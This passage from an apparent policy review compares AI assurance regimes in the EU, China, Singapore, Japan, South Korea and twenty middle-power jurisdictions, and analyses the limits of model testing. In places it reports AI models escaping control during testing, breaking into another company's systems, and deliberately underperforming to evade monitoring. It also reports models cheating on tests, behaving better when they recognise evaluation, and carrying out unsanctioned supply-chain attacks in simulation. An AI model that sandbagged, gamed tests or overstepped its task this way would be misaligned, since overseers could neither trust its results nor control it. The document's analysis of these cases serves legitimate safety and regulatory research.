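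*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Office sent formal requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by 6 December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Most of the published questions concern the companies' procedures, although the models' behaviour prompted the inquiries.

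The companies may not have broken the law. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service, though this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A separate exemption covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. Such exemptions make sense for most products, whose prototypes rarely endanger anyone outside the laboratory, but a frontier model can attack a company on another continent before it has been sold to anyone.

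*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) considers whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. A developer can put a system into service by supplying it "for own use in the Union". On this reading, the Act could cover a system that employees in Europe use for their ordinary work, but not one still being tested. Pistillo, who works for the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, treats the question as open. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped negotiate the Act for the Greens, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

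Another argument avoids much of the dispute over internal use. Developers of models that the Act covers must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If a developer later sells a model that escaped during testing, the Commission could argue that the developer's earlier risk assessment was inadequate. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking see the incidents similarly. This seems the Commission's most promising argument, but it would not help with a model that the developer never releases.

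The gap is good evidence that older regulation shapes assurance. European legislators took most of their concepts from product regulation, which applies when products reach the market. Those concepts fit badly when a company's most dangerous model may be one it does not release. The theory that technology determines the method predicts rules that apply as soon as a model becomes dangerous.

### China's tests of what a model says

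China regulated generative AI by extending its controls on online speech. In 2018 it began requiring internet services to assess their own security and report to the authorities if the services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, began requiring such services to register their recommendation algorithms. The interim measures of 2023 applied both duties to generative AI services for the public.

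A company that has trained its own model assesses it and submits the results to the provincial office of the CAC. The national office makes the final decision. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials also test the models with batches of questions. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 services. Apps that only call a registered model go through a simpler local procedure. According to the University of Turku, local regulators have acted against unregistered services.

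The details are in a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in February 2024. A national standard with the same basic design, GB/T 45654, replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 document set these minimum figures:

| What the company checks | Sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
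| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The company writes the questions itself and must update them at least once a month. They cover 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include breaches of privacy, commercial wrongdoing and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive, because the questions the model should answer cover topics such as China's political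 system and history.

These tests measure how often a service gives an unacceptable answer to the sort of question its developer expected. They are useful for that, and an official with little technical training can understand the result. But a pass rate counts all failures equally, so a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, whether those answers are mildly offensive or extremely dangerous.

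Pass rates are also a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of forbidden requests, which is just enough to pass, and an attacker tries fifty wordings of one request. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but would still usually be far above 5 per cent.

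A refusal also does not show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The 31 risks include no separate category for biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, and question-and-answer tests reveal little about what an AI agent would do with access to a computer network. People who download an open model can remove its safeguards. The interim measures exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The EU's rules have a similar gap for internal models, because both the EU and China adapted systems for regulating what reaches the public.

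The structural explanation of numerical tests fits China poorly, because China has the most explicit pass rates in AI regulation even though its internet regulator has little reason to fear the courts. Porter's theory fits better, because a central government that does not fully trust provincial officials or private companies has good reason to give them all the same numbers. The functional prediction that hierarchical countries certify early also fits China's treatment of public chatbots, but the fit is limited because China exempts systems closed to the public.

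### China's newer documents on severe risks

China has paid more attention to severe risks since it wrote these tests. TC260 published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second warns that people could lose control of advanced systems, or use them to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends technical and organisational precautions but has no pass rates or penalties, so it is closer to NIST's framework than to the Chinese rules for chatbots.

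Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, published a more detailed framework in July 2025. It covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks a risk that a developer must not accept. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. The framework closely resembles the safety frameworks of American developers, which suggests that researchers borrow from each other despite the rivalry between their governments.

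According to the University of Turku, an amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger risk assessment of AI. In April, ten government departments issued a trial guideline on ethics. It requires organisations working on AI to set up internal ethics committees and to send high-risk work, including systems that make autonomous decisions in safety-critical areas, to experts organised by the government. China, like the EU, therefore combines tests of models with checks on organisations.

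The best explanation for China's approach is that an internet regulator took charge of AI first and used the methods it already had. China has so far responded to severe risks mainly with guidance, partly because officials can judge a chatbot's answer more easily than a model's capacity to escape human control. If China introduced compulsory hacking tests but still relied on committees for loss of control, that would support this second explanation.

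### Singapore, Japan and South Korea

Singapore relies mostly on voluntary testing, Japan on guidance and South Korea on a general law, so the phrase "Asian approach" overstates how much they have in common.

In 2022, Singapore launched AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to check their own systems. It combines software tests of fairness, robustness and explainability with questions about the company's procedures, arranged under eleven principles. It has no passing score. The first version suited systems that classify data or images, so Singapore launched Project Moonshot, a companion toolkit for language models, in 2024.

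In 2025 Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testers. The testers often lacked suitable test data and had to create it for each application. They learned to examine an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. The pilot provides practical evidence about ordinary business uses, but it was not designed to test whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe.

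Trade explains the design of AI Verify better than precedent does. Singapore has mapped AI Verify onto NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 so that companies can reuse the same checks abroad, which is valuable in a small country that depends on foreign markets. The closest precedent is in finance, where Singapore's central bank issued principles for the fair and accountable use of AI in 2018 and then worked with banks to turn them into assessment methods.

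Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use, and sets no fines for developers. The government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, and it expects companies to cooperate. Two ministries published detailed expectations in voluntary guidelines for business in 2024. Japan also founded an AI safety institute that year, and the institute has written guides to evaluating models and to red-teaming.

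The institute belongs to Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, which already certified the security of computer products, so part of its model came from information security. Japan's reliance on advice resembles its long tradition of administrative guidance, in which officials persuade companies without issuing formal orders. It also fits the leniency of Japanese safety inspectors. Regulatory style explains more in Japan than in the other two countries. But Japanese law required companies to test new chemicals in stages, so Japan has not relied on guidance for every risk. Its wish to attract AI investment is a serious alternative explanation for its reliance on advice.

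South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies whose systems have a "high impact", for example in health care or hiring, must manage risks, provide human oversight and keep records of their safety measures. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations may have to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The Act encourages outside certification but does not generally require it, so most of its compulsory duties are process assurance.

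Much of this was copied from other laws. The high-impact category resembles the EU's high-risk one, and the computing threshold is the same as in California's SB 53 and ten times the EU's. Large foreign companies must also appoint a local representative, as South Korea's data-protection law already required. The penalties seem to come more from industrial policy. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year to give companies time to adapt.

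## Systematic comparisons of AI rules across countries

Researchers who read AI laws one country at a time can pick out the provisions that suit a theory. A stated method makes this harder because they have to ask the same questions about every country.

Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, compare the European Union with the United States using two ideas from political science, regulatory style and policy style. Policy style is a government's usual way of making policy, such as whether it anticipates problems or reacts to them. They find that the EU tries to anticipate how AI risks will develop and to cover them with one comprehensive set of rules, while the United States legislates one sector at a time or once a specific risk is clear. The US federal approach is mostly voluntary, but the states have passed many binding laws.

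One comparison of American and EU AI rules concludes that the American approach is stricter in practice because it is easier to enforce. It also argues that Americans can learn more as they go, since one state can try a rule and others can copy it, while the EU's comprehensive structure is hard to adapt.

### Is the American approach easier to enforce?

The argument about learning holds up fairly well for frontier models. For example, New York based its law on California's, while the EU's main change in 2026 was to postpone duties.

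The argument about enforcement is weaker. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million in the EU and $1 million under California's SB 53. But a large maximum means little if regulators never impose it, and most of the EU's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Harcourt and her co-authors are therefore more convincing about uses such as hiring, where some American rules are already in force, than about the most capable models.

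The most forceful intervention so far, the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026, was American. But it was based on federal export controls, so it is weak evidence for a claim about state-by-state rule-making.

*A Question of (Regulatory) Style?*, an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, said that much would depend on how the EU enforced the AI Act. It also proposed possible explanations for regulatory style: economic rivalry between "digital empires", pressure groups, attitudes to risk, and the different federal structures of the EU and the United States. Looking for explanations is sensible because, if Vogel is right that American regulators were more precautionary than European ones until about 1990, the present contrast between anticipation and reaction cannot be a fixed national habit.

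### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) codes many more rules but leaves out the United States and China. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that matters as a market or rule-maker but hosts no frontier developer. The sample is the EU, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The United Kingdom fits the definition only if Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is treated as part of an American company.

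Five researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026, using the same search terms everywhere. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or responded to a risk specific to such systems. Loss of control and help with biological or chemical weapons always counted as such risks. The researchers extracted provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence.

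The final dataset contains 101 documents, 382 provisions and 205 recorded absences. Only 85 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. South Africa has no relevant provisions of any kind.

Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions on evaluation and verification, the subject closest to assurance. There are 136 of these provisions, and the categories below overlap.

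| Feature of the provision | Number out of 136 |
|---|---|
| Provides for self-assessment | 90 |
| Allows or requires an independent third party | 30 |
| Makes a national authority responsible for evaluation | 30 |
| Creates institutions or programmes without requiring any evaluation | 23 |
| Is in binding law | 6 |
| Calls for tests of whether people can control or stop the system | 4 |
| Calls for tests of how much the model adds to what a user could already do | 2 |

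Four of the six binding provisions require an evaluation. Two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law, apply to the company that built the model. The paper's abstract mentions only the EU requirement, so the Korean one may be weaker than the count suggests. Most of the 136 provisions specify a kind of check but not the result needed to pass.

Schwab and colleagues sort the more active governments into four groups:

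- The EU makes the developer responsible for evaluation.
- Britain, Japan and Canada build government testing bodies, which developers cooperate with voluntarily.
- Singapore and India publish methods and let companies decide whether to use them.
- Australia and the UAE rely on bodies that already had authority, such as a government department over its suppliers or a central bank over its banks.

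These groups do not match familiar cultural ties. Britain is grouped with Japan, while Australia, which inherited much of its legal system from Britain, is grouped with the UAE. Rules also vary widely within Australia. New South Wales accounts for 13 of the country's 25 evaluation provisions, and its agencies must check whether an AI system resists being shut down.

### Borrowing from banks and data protection

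Governments that ask for independent evaluation have usually taken the idea from another field. The UAE's central bank tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, which is how banks already manage other suppliers. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, has the most explicit system of third-party certification in the sample. Its data-protection commissioner runs it under his existing powers to accredit certifiers. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, as regulators do in finance and product standards.

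Jurisdictions also rely mostly on existing institutions to govern AI. Schwab and colleagues list 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI, of which 113 existed before they took on that role. Only four of the 31 bodies created for AI have enforcement powers, and one of those four has only been proposed, in the Kenyan bill. Eleven jurisdictions have an institution that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

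Examples from the UAE and South Korea support the view that AI rules follow the habits of a sector at least as well as the view that they follow the habits of a nation. If national habits were decisive, one country's documents should resemble each other more than they resemble foreign documents on the same subject. In the UAE, however, the federal ministry's AI principles are advisory, while the central bank's guidance works almost like binding law because a bank that ignores it risks its licence. South Korea's AI law creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, yet guidance for its financial sector asks companies to report some AI incidents immediately. Financial supervisors in both countries used their existing relationship with the companies they license, which neither country's general AI policy did.

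This evidence calls for caution. Two of the four examples of borrowed evaluation come from the UAE, and the other two are bills that have not passed. Bank supervisors also learn from each other through bodies such as the Basel Committee, so their similar methods may result from international copying. National habits could still determine which regulator takes charge of AI. Schwab and colleagues themselves offer reliance on older institutions as a hypothesis to explain the pattern.

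Informal pressure on companies works in quite different legal cultures, at least when the official giving the advice has some hold over the company. Japan provides the best evidence for a national regulatory style. An expert told the researchers that Japanese companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". But the UAE's central bank gets similar obedience, and in Chile a consumer agency's recommendation led commercial chatbots to identify themselves as AI.

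Rules borrowed from other fields can fail to cover new risks. A reporting rule written for banks or personal data applies when there is a suspicious transaction, a service failure or a data breach. If a model escaped its developer's control without causing any of these, there might be no duty to report it.

### What coding a law leaves out

Schwab and colleagues coded what documents require, but did not observe whether anyone runs the tests. They generally made one record for each section of a document, so a government that writes many short sections appears more active. Their categories come partly from the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. Each jurisdiction had one main researcher, so differences between researchers could look like differences between countries. Outside experts did check the findings for all twenty jurisdictions.

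Translation is another risk. The team used AI to translate documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, and checked the translations by translating them back. The AI model Claude Opus also helped produce 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher checked every field against the original source.

The choice of what to include matters even more. The mapping excludes companies' voluntary commitments and anything concerning defence or national security. Applied to the United States, these exclusions would probably remove both the White House accord and the National Security Agency's secret benchmarks, and with them much of American frontier assurance. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) proposes a taxonomy that begins with the question of what counts as AI regulation.

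*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) assesses a whole portfolio of official documents for each government instead of only its best-known law. It covers the policies of China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU as they stood in mid-August 2026. Each score must refer to the provision that justifies it. A country gets no credit just for having more computing power or a larger economy, which makes it easier to separate state capacity from the quality of the rules. But the framework judges policies only as written, and the researchers chose the eight governments for their differences, so the sample cannot show how common any approach is.

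Other researchers analyse the wording of the rules. *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation* (Sloane and Wüllhorst) examines 129 enacted and unenacted regulations from Europe, the United States and Canada. The review ended in mid-2024, before most rules on frontier models existed. *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility* (Nizza, 2025) uses computational text analysis to compare EU and American AI law.

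A computer can process far more text than five researchers can, but wording is a poor guide to legal force. Schwab and colleagues found 94 provisions phrased as requirements, most of them outside binding law. Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI, for example, uses mandatory language throughout but creates no legally enforceable duty, so a program that counted the word "must" could easily misclassify it as a statute.

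### One model and five audiences

The matched-company studies of the 1990s suggest that researchers could also compare regimes by following one company through several of them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

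OpenAI announced the rating two days earlier in *Path to Astra* (2026). It also disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents, not including Astra, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the main test results, including work by three outside organisations: SecureBio on biology, Irregular on hacking, and Gray Swan on malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. For the EU, OpenAI published a *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

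Less public information is available about the government testers. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, reports that the US government was among Astra's first testers. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), from brainai-pro.pages.dev, gives a fuller account, but of earlier models. The American centre, CAISI, evaluated those models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and the British institute attacked their safeguards in a continuing programme. In the table, we assume that these arrangements still apply.

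| Audience | Evidence about the model | Evidence about the company | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Published summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | Published safety framework; incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Yes |
| European Union | Public summary of training data; evaluation results for the AI Office | Safety framework and incident reports for the AI Office | Yes, though the code explaining the safety duties is voluntary |
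| CAISI (United States) | Access to test dangerous abilities and AI agents | Not the purpose of the tests | No |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Access to test safeguards | Not the purpose of the tests | No |
| The public | Test scores, outside testers' results and known weaknesses | Account of delays, training pauses and internal safeguards | Partly, under California's law |

How a government body checks AI depends more on the kind of institution it is than on its country. California and CAISI are both American, but California requires documents, while CAISI tests models and is much closer in its work to the British institute. Both testing bodies employ scientists but cannot compel a developer to cooperate, whereas California has legal powers but no comparable testing staff.

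National differences are more visible between California and the EU. Both ask for similar documents, but California makes developers publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, while the EU has them send their detailed safety reports to officials. This fits Jasanoff's account, in which Americans expect to challenge the evidence and Europeans more often leave it to trusted bodies. The difference also has a practical explanation, because a detailed report on how a model hacks would be dangerous to publish.

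The EU's public document instead discloses that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including text from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. It also describes how the company's web crawler treats sites that refuse permission. It contains no safety test results, so someone who read only this document would not learn that Astra can hack.

OpenAI, rather than any of the five audiences, set the level at which Astra would be too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Its own safety framework defines this level as "Critical". For one biology test, in which a model predicts how mutations change a protein, OpenAI chose a provisional threshold of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI acknowledges that such thresholds are difficult to set. The company chose both the test and the threshold,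 which many of the rules in the twenty-jurisdiction mapping would also allow.

The table covers the same model throughout, so differences between models cannot explain the variation, but differences in legal power could. The British institute may ask OpenAI for less than it wants because OpenAI can refuse. The EU may also have much better information than the public record suggests, since outsiders cannot read what the AI Office receives.

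OpenAI's own choices also matter. It signed the EU's voluntary code, and it admits in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. A more secretive developer might have published much less under the same laws. OpenAI can also reuse a test it ran for one government to satisfy another, as chemical manufacturers did, so similar evidence does not prove that the governments asked for similar things.

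Comparing OpenAI with Meta, which did not sign the EU's code, would help to separate the effect of the law from that of the developer's choices. If the AI Office received equally detailed evidence from both companies, the law would probably be the reason. If Meta supplied much less, OpenAI's evidence would reflect both the law and its decision to sign the code.

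## Experiments and trials: what testing a model catches and misses

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models could break into the best-protected simulated network it had built. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers planted no way in, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

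A review of OpenAI's procedures could not have established this. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network was smaller than a typical company's, and no security staff were on duty to notice an intruder. An early set-up error also gave the models access to some resources outside the intended boundary, although neither obtained login credentials. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but only weak evidence that a customer could get them to do it.

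In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) describes two tasks. In the first, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The second task was to attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and captured the network in one of ten attempts. Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model, so governments had good reason to want these results quickly.

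A hacking test needs only computers, but the most direct test of biological risk needs people in a laboratory, because the main worry is that a model will help someone without training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the rest with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. Still, a model that answers biology questions as well as an expert does not necessarily enable a novice to do an expert's laboratory work.

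### What a clean result proves

Testers often want to show that a model never does something, such as help with a forbidden request. Suppose it helps with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

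| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that could still occur in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 41 | 7% | 70,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

(The first two rows use the exact formula, because 3/*n* is slightly too high for small samples.)

Even 3,000 clean trials are therefore compatible with about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Under China's rules, a chatbot that refused all 300 forbidden questions would pass easily, but the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 1 per cent. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million clean trials. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a long hacking run at about $10, so three million would cost about $30 million.

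These bounds also assume that the trials resemble real use. Kimi K3's 41 failures put its success rate below about 7 per cent, but only for browser flaws like those in the test. If a tester writes 100 forbidden requests and rewords each one 30 times, the 3,000 trials may provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones, which would raise the bound to 3 per cent. The bound also may not apply to an attacker, who will not choose requests at random.

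Tests are much better at proving danger than safety, because one success shows that a model can do something. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on that network, which, by the same calculation in reverse, puts its success rate there above about 78 per cent. A government that relies mainly on tests will therefore get clear warnings about dangerous models but only weak evidence that the others are safe.

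### How hard the tester tries

Testers usually limit the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that a model can read and write on each attempt at a task. AISI and the security company Irregular set much higher limits than usual on some of their private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled.

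AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times between those figures, so each doubling would add a little over 5 percentage points. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would report about 17 or 18 per cent. If the legal threshold were 20 per cent, the tester's budget would determine whether the model was legal.

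In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) then checked whether the pattern extended beyond hacking. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models the same tools and budgets on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and reused AISI's results from two hacking tests. Larger budgets helped substantially on several benchmarks but less on others. Newer models usually gained more, so a fixed budget can understate progress as well as ability.

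In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the models whether each answer was right and let them try again. Hackers get similar feedback because they can usually see whether they have broken in, but a doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis does not. The researchers therefore ran a second version without feedback, and repeated attempts still helped. The case for large token budgets is strongest in hacking. AISI notes that METR's results suggest extra tokens may not keep helping on all software tasks.

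Scores can also be too high because a model cheated, so testers have to read what it did before they can trust its score. CAISI found GPT-5 looking up solutions online three times during a test of 40 hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models took shortcuts or broke the rules in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of AISI's runs.

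Two governments could therefore publish different results for the same model even if their regulatory cultures were the same. The budget may depend partly on state capacity, since generous tests cost more.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it normally does, or hide an ability. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use. They asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, were tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92, so many of the tests were easy to spot.

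Developers have found the same thing. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports its safety tests, says that the model's output mentioned being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, its behaviour got worse in some cases. This is more worrying than the remarks, because it suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

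In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that models answered apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously and reasoned at greater length, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer did. A low rate of such remarks is therefore poor evidence that a model has not recognised the user.

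As a remedy, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Both seem right. Samples of real use would show whether the test results were typical, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs evidence before anyone has used the model.

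Evaluation awareness undermines some results more than others. A model that recognizes a test can fake a low score or a refusal, but it cannot fake breaking into a network, so AISI's December result stands whether or not the models knew they were being tested.

### Tests that become too easy

AISI tracks progress by estimating the longest task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take an expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that in February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

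The suite then began to run out of tasks hard enough to measure the models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI could calculate a time horizon only because it limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledges understates their ability. Without the limit, success rates were too high for the calculation to work.

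The simulated networks have also become outdated quickly. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture The Last Ones, in April 2026, and by July four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had also done so. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's annual AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

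A test that the best models always pass can still warn of danger, but it cannot show how much more dangerous the next model is. This is a problem for rules that rely on comparing models, such as the provision in the EU's code of practice that lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. Two models with perfect scores on the same hacking test would look equally dangerous even if one was far more capable.

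### Too little time

AISI and CAISI published what they called a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark, so it had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. The report was useful because it was quick, and its main finding, that Kimi K3 was well behind the leaders, did not need much precision. A claim that the model was just below a danger threshold would have needed a more precise estimate.

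More time does not help if the developer keeps changing the model. In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, the model captured The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A newer version did so in six of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to rule out luck, but the newer version also captured a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that its estimates can change as much with a later version of a model as with a new model.

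Difficult tests also take time to build. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI published the model's Zero Energy result almost three months later. Trials with people are even slower. The biology trial ran in the summer of 2025, and developers had released better models by the time its results came out in 2026. Its results therefore provide little evidence about current models, though its design is still useful.

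France's AI evaluation institute recommends first working out which results would change a decision, then starting with light tests and going deeper only where they find something. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice. The approach suits a small institute, but a light test may find nothing if the model needs a large budget to show its capabilities.

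### Models that stay inside the company

An outside tester can examine only the models that a developer shares. These can include unreleased models. Anthropic, for example, let AISI test Mythos Preview, which it had declined to release publicly. But the developer chooses which version to share and when, and its staff may already be using a more capable one.

Internal use can also differ from the test. Employees may run a model with weaker filters, wider permissions and much larger token budgets than customers get. Testers can reproduce some of these conditions. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, for instance, AISI switched off the filters that block hacking and tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI ran the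 test in simulation and did not claim to have reproduced conditions inside OpenAI.

Outsiders need a developer's internal logs and interviews, which METR used in its work at Anthropic, to learn how often the developer's own agents misbehave at work. They cannot learn this from experiments. Tests of released models are therefore least informative about AI-accelerated research and loss of control, the risks that arise earliest inside a company.

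### Joint tests by several governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes testing bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. It has run three joint exercises, which are the nearest thing to a cross-national experiment on AI testing.

| Exercise | Who led it | What they tested |
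|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | One model's general knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and Britain | Two open models' safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud) and Britain (hacking) | AI agents that carry out tasks with tools |

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the network's first exercise as a proof of concept. The exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1 and focused more on how to test together than on what the model could do.

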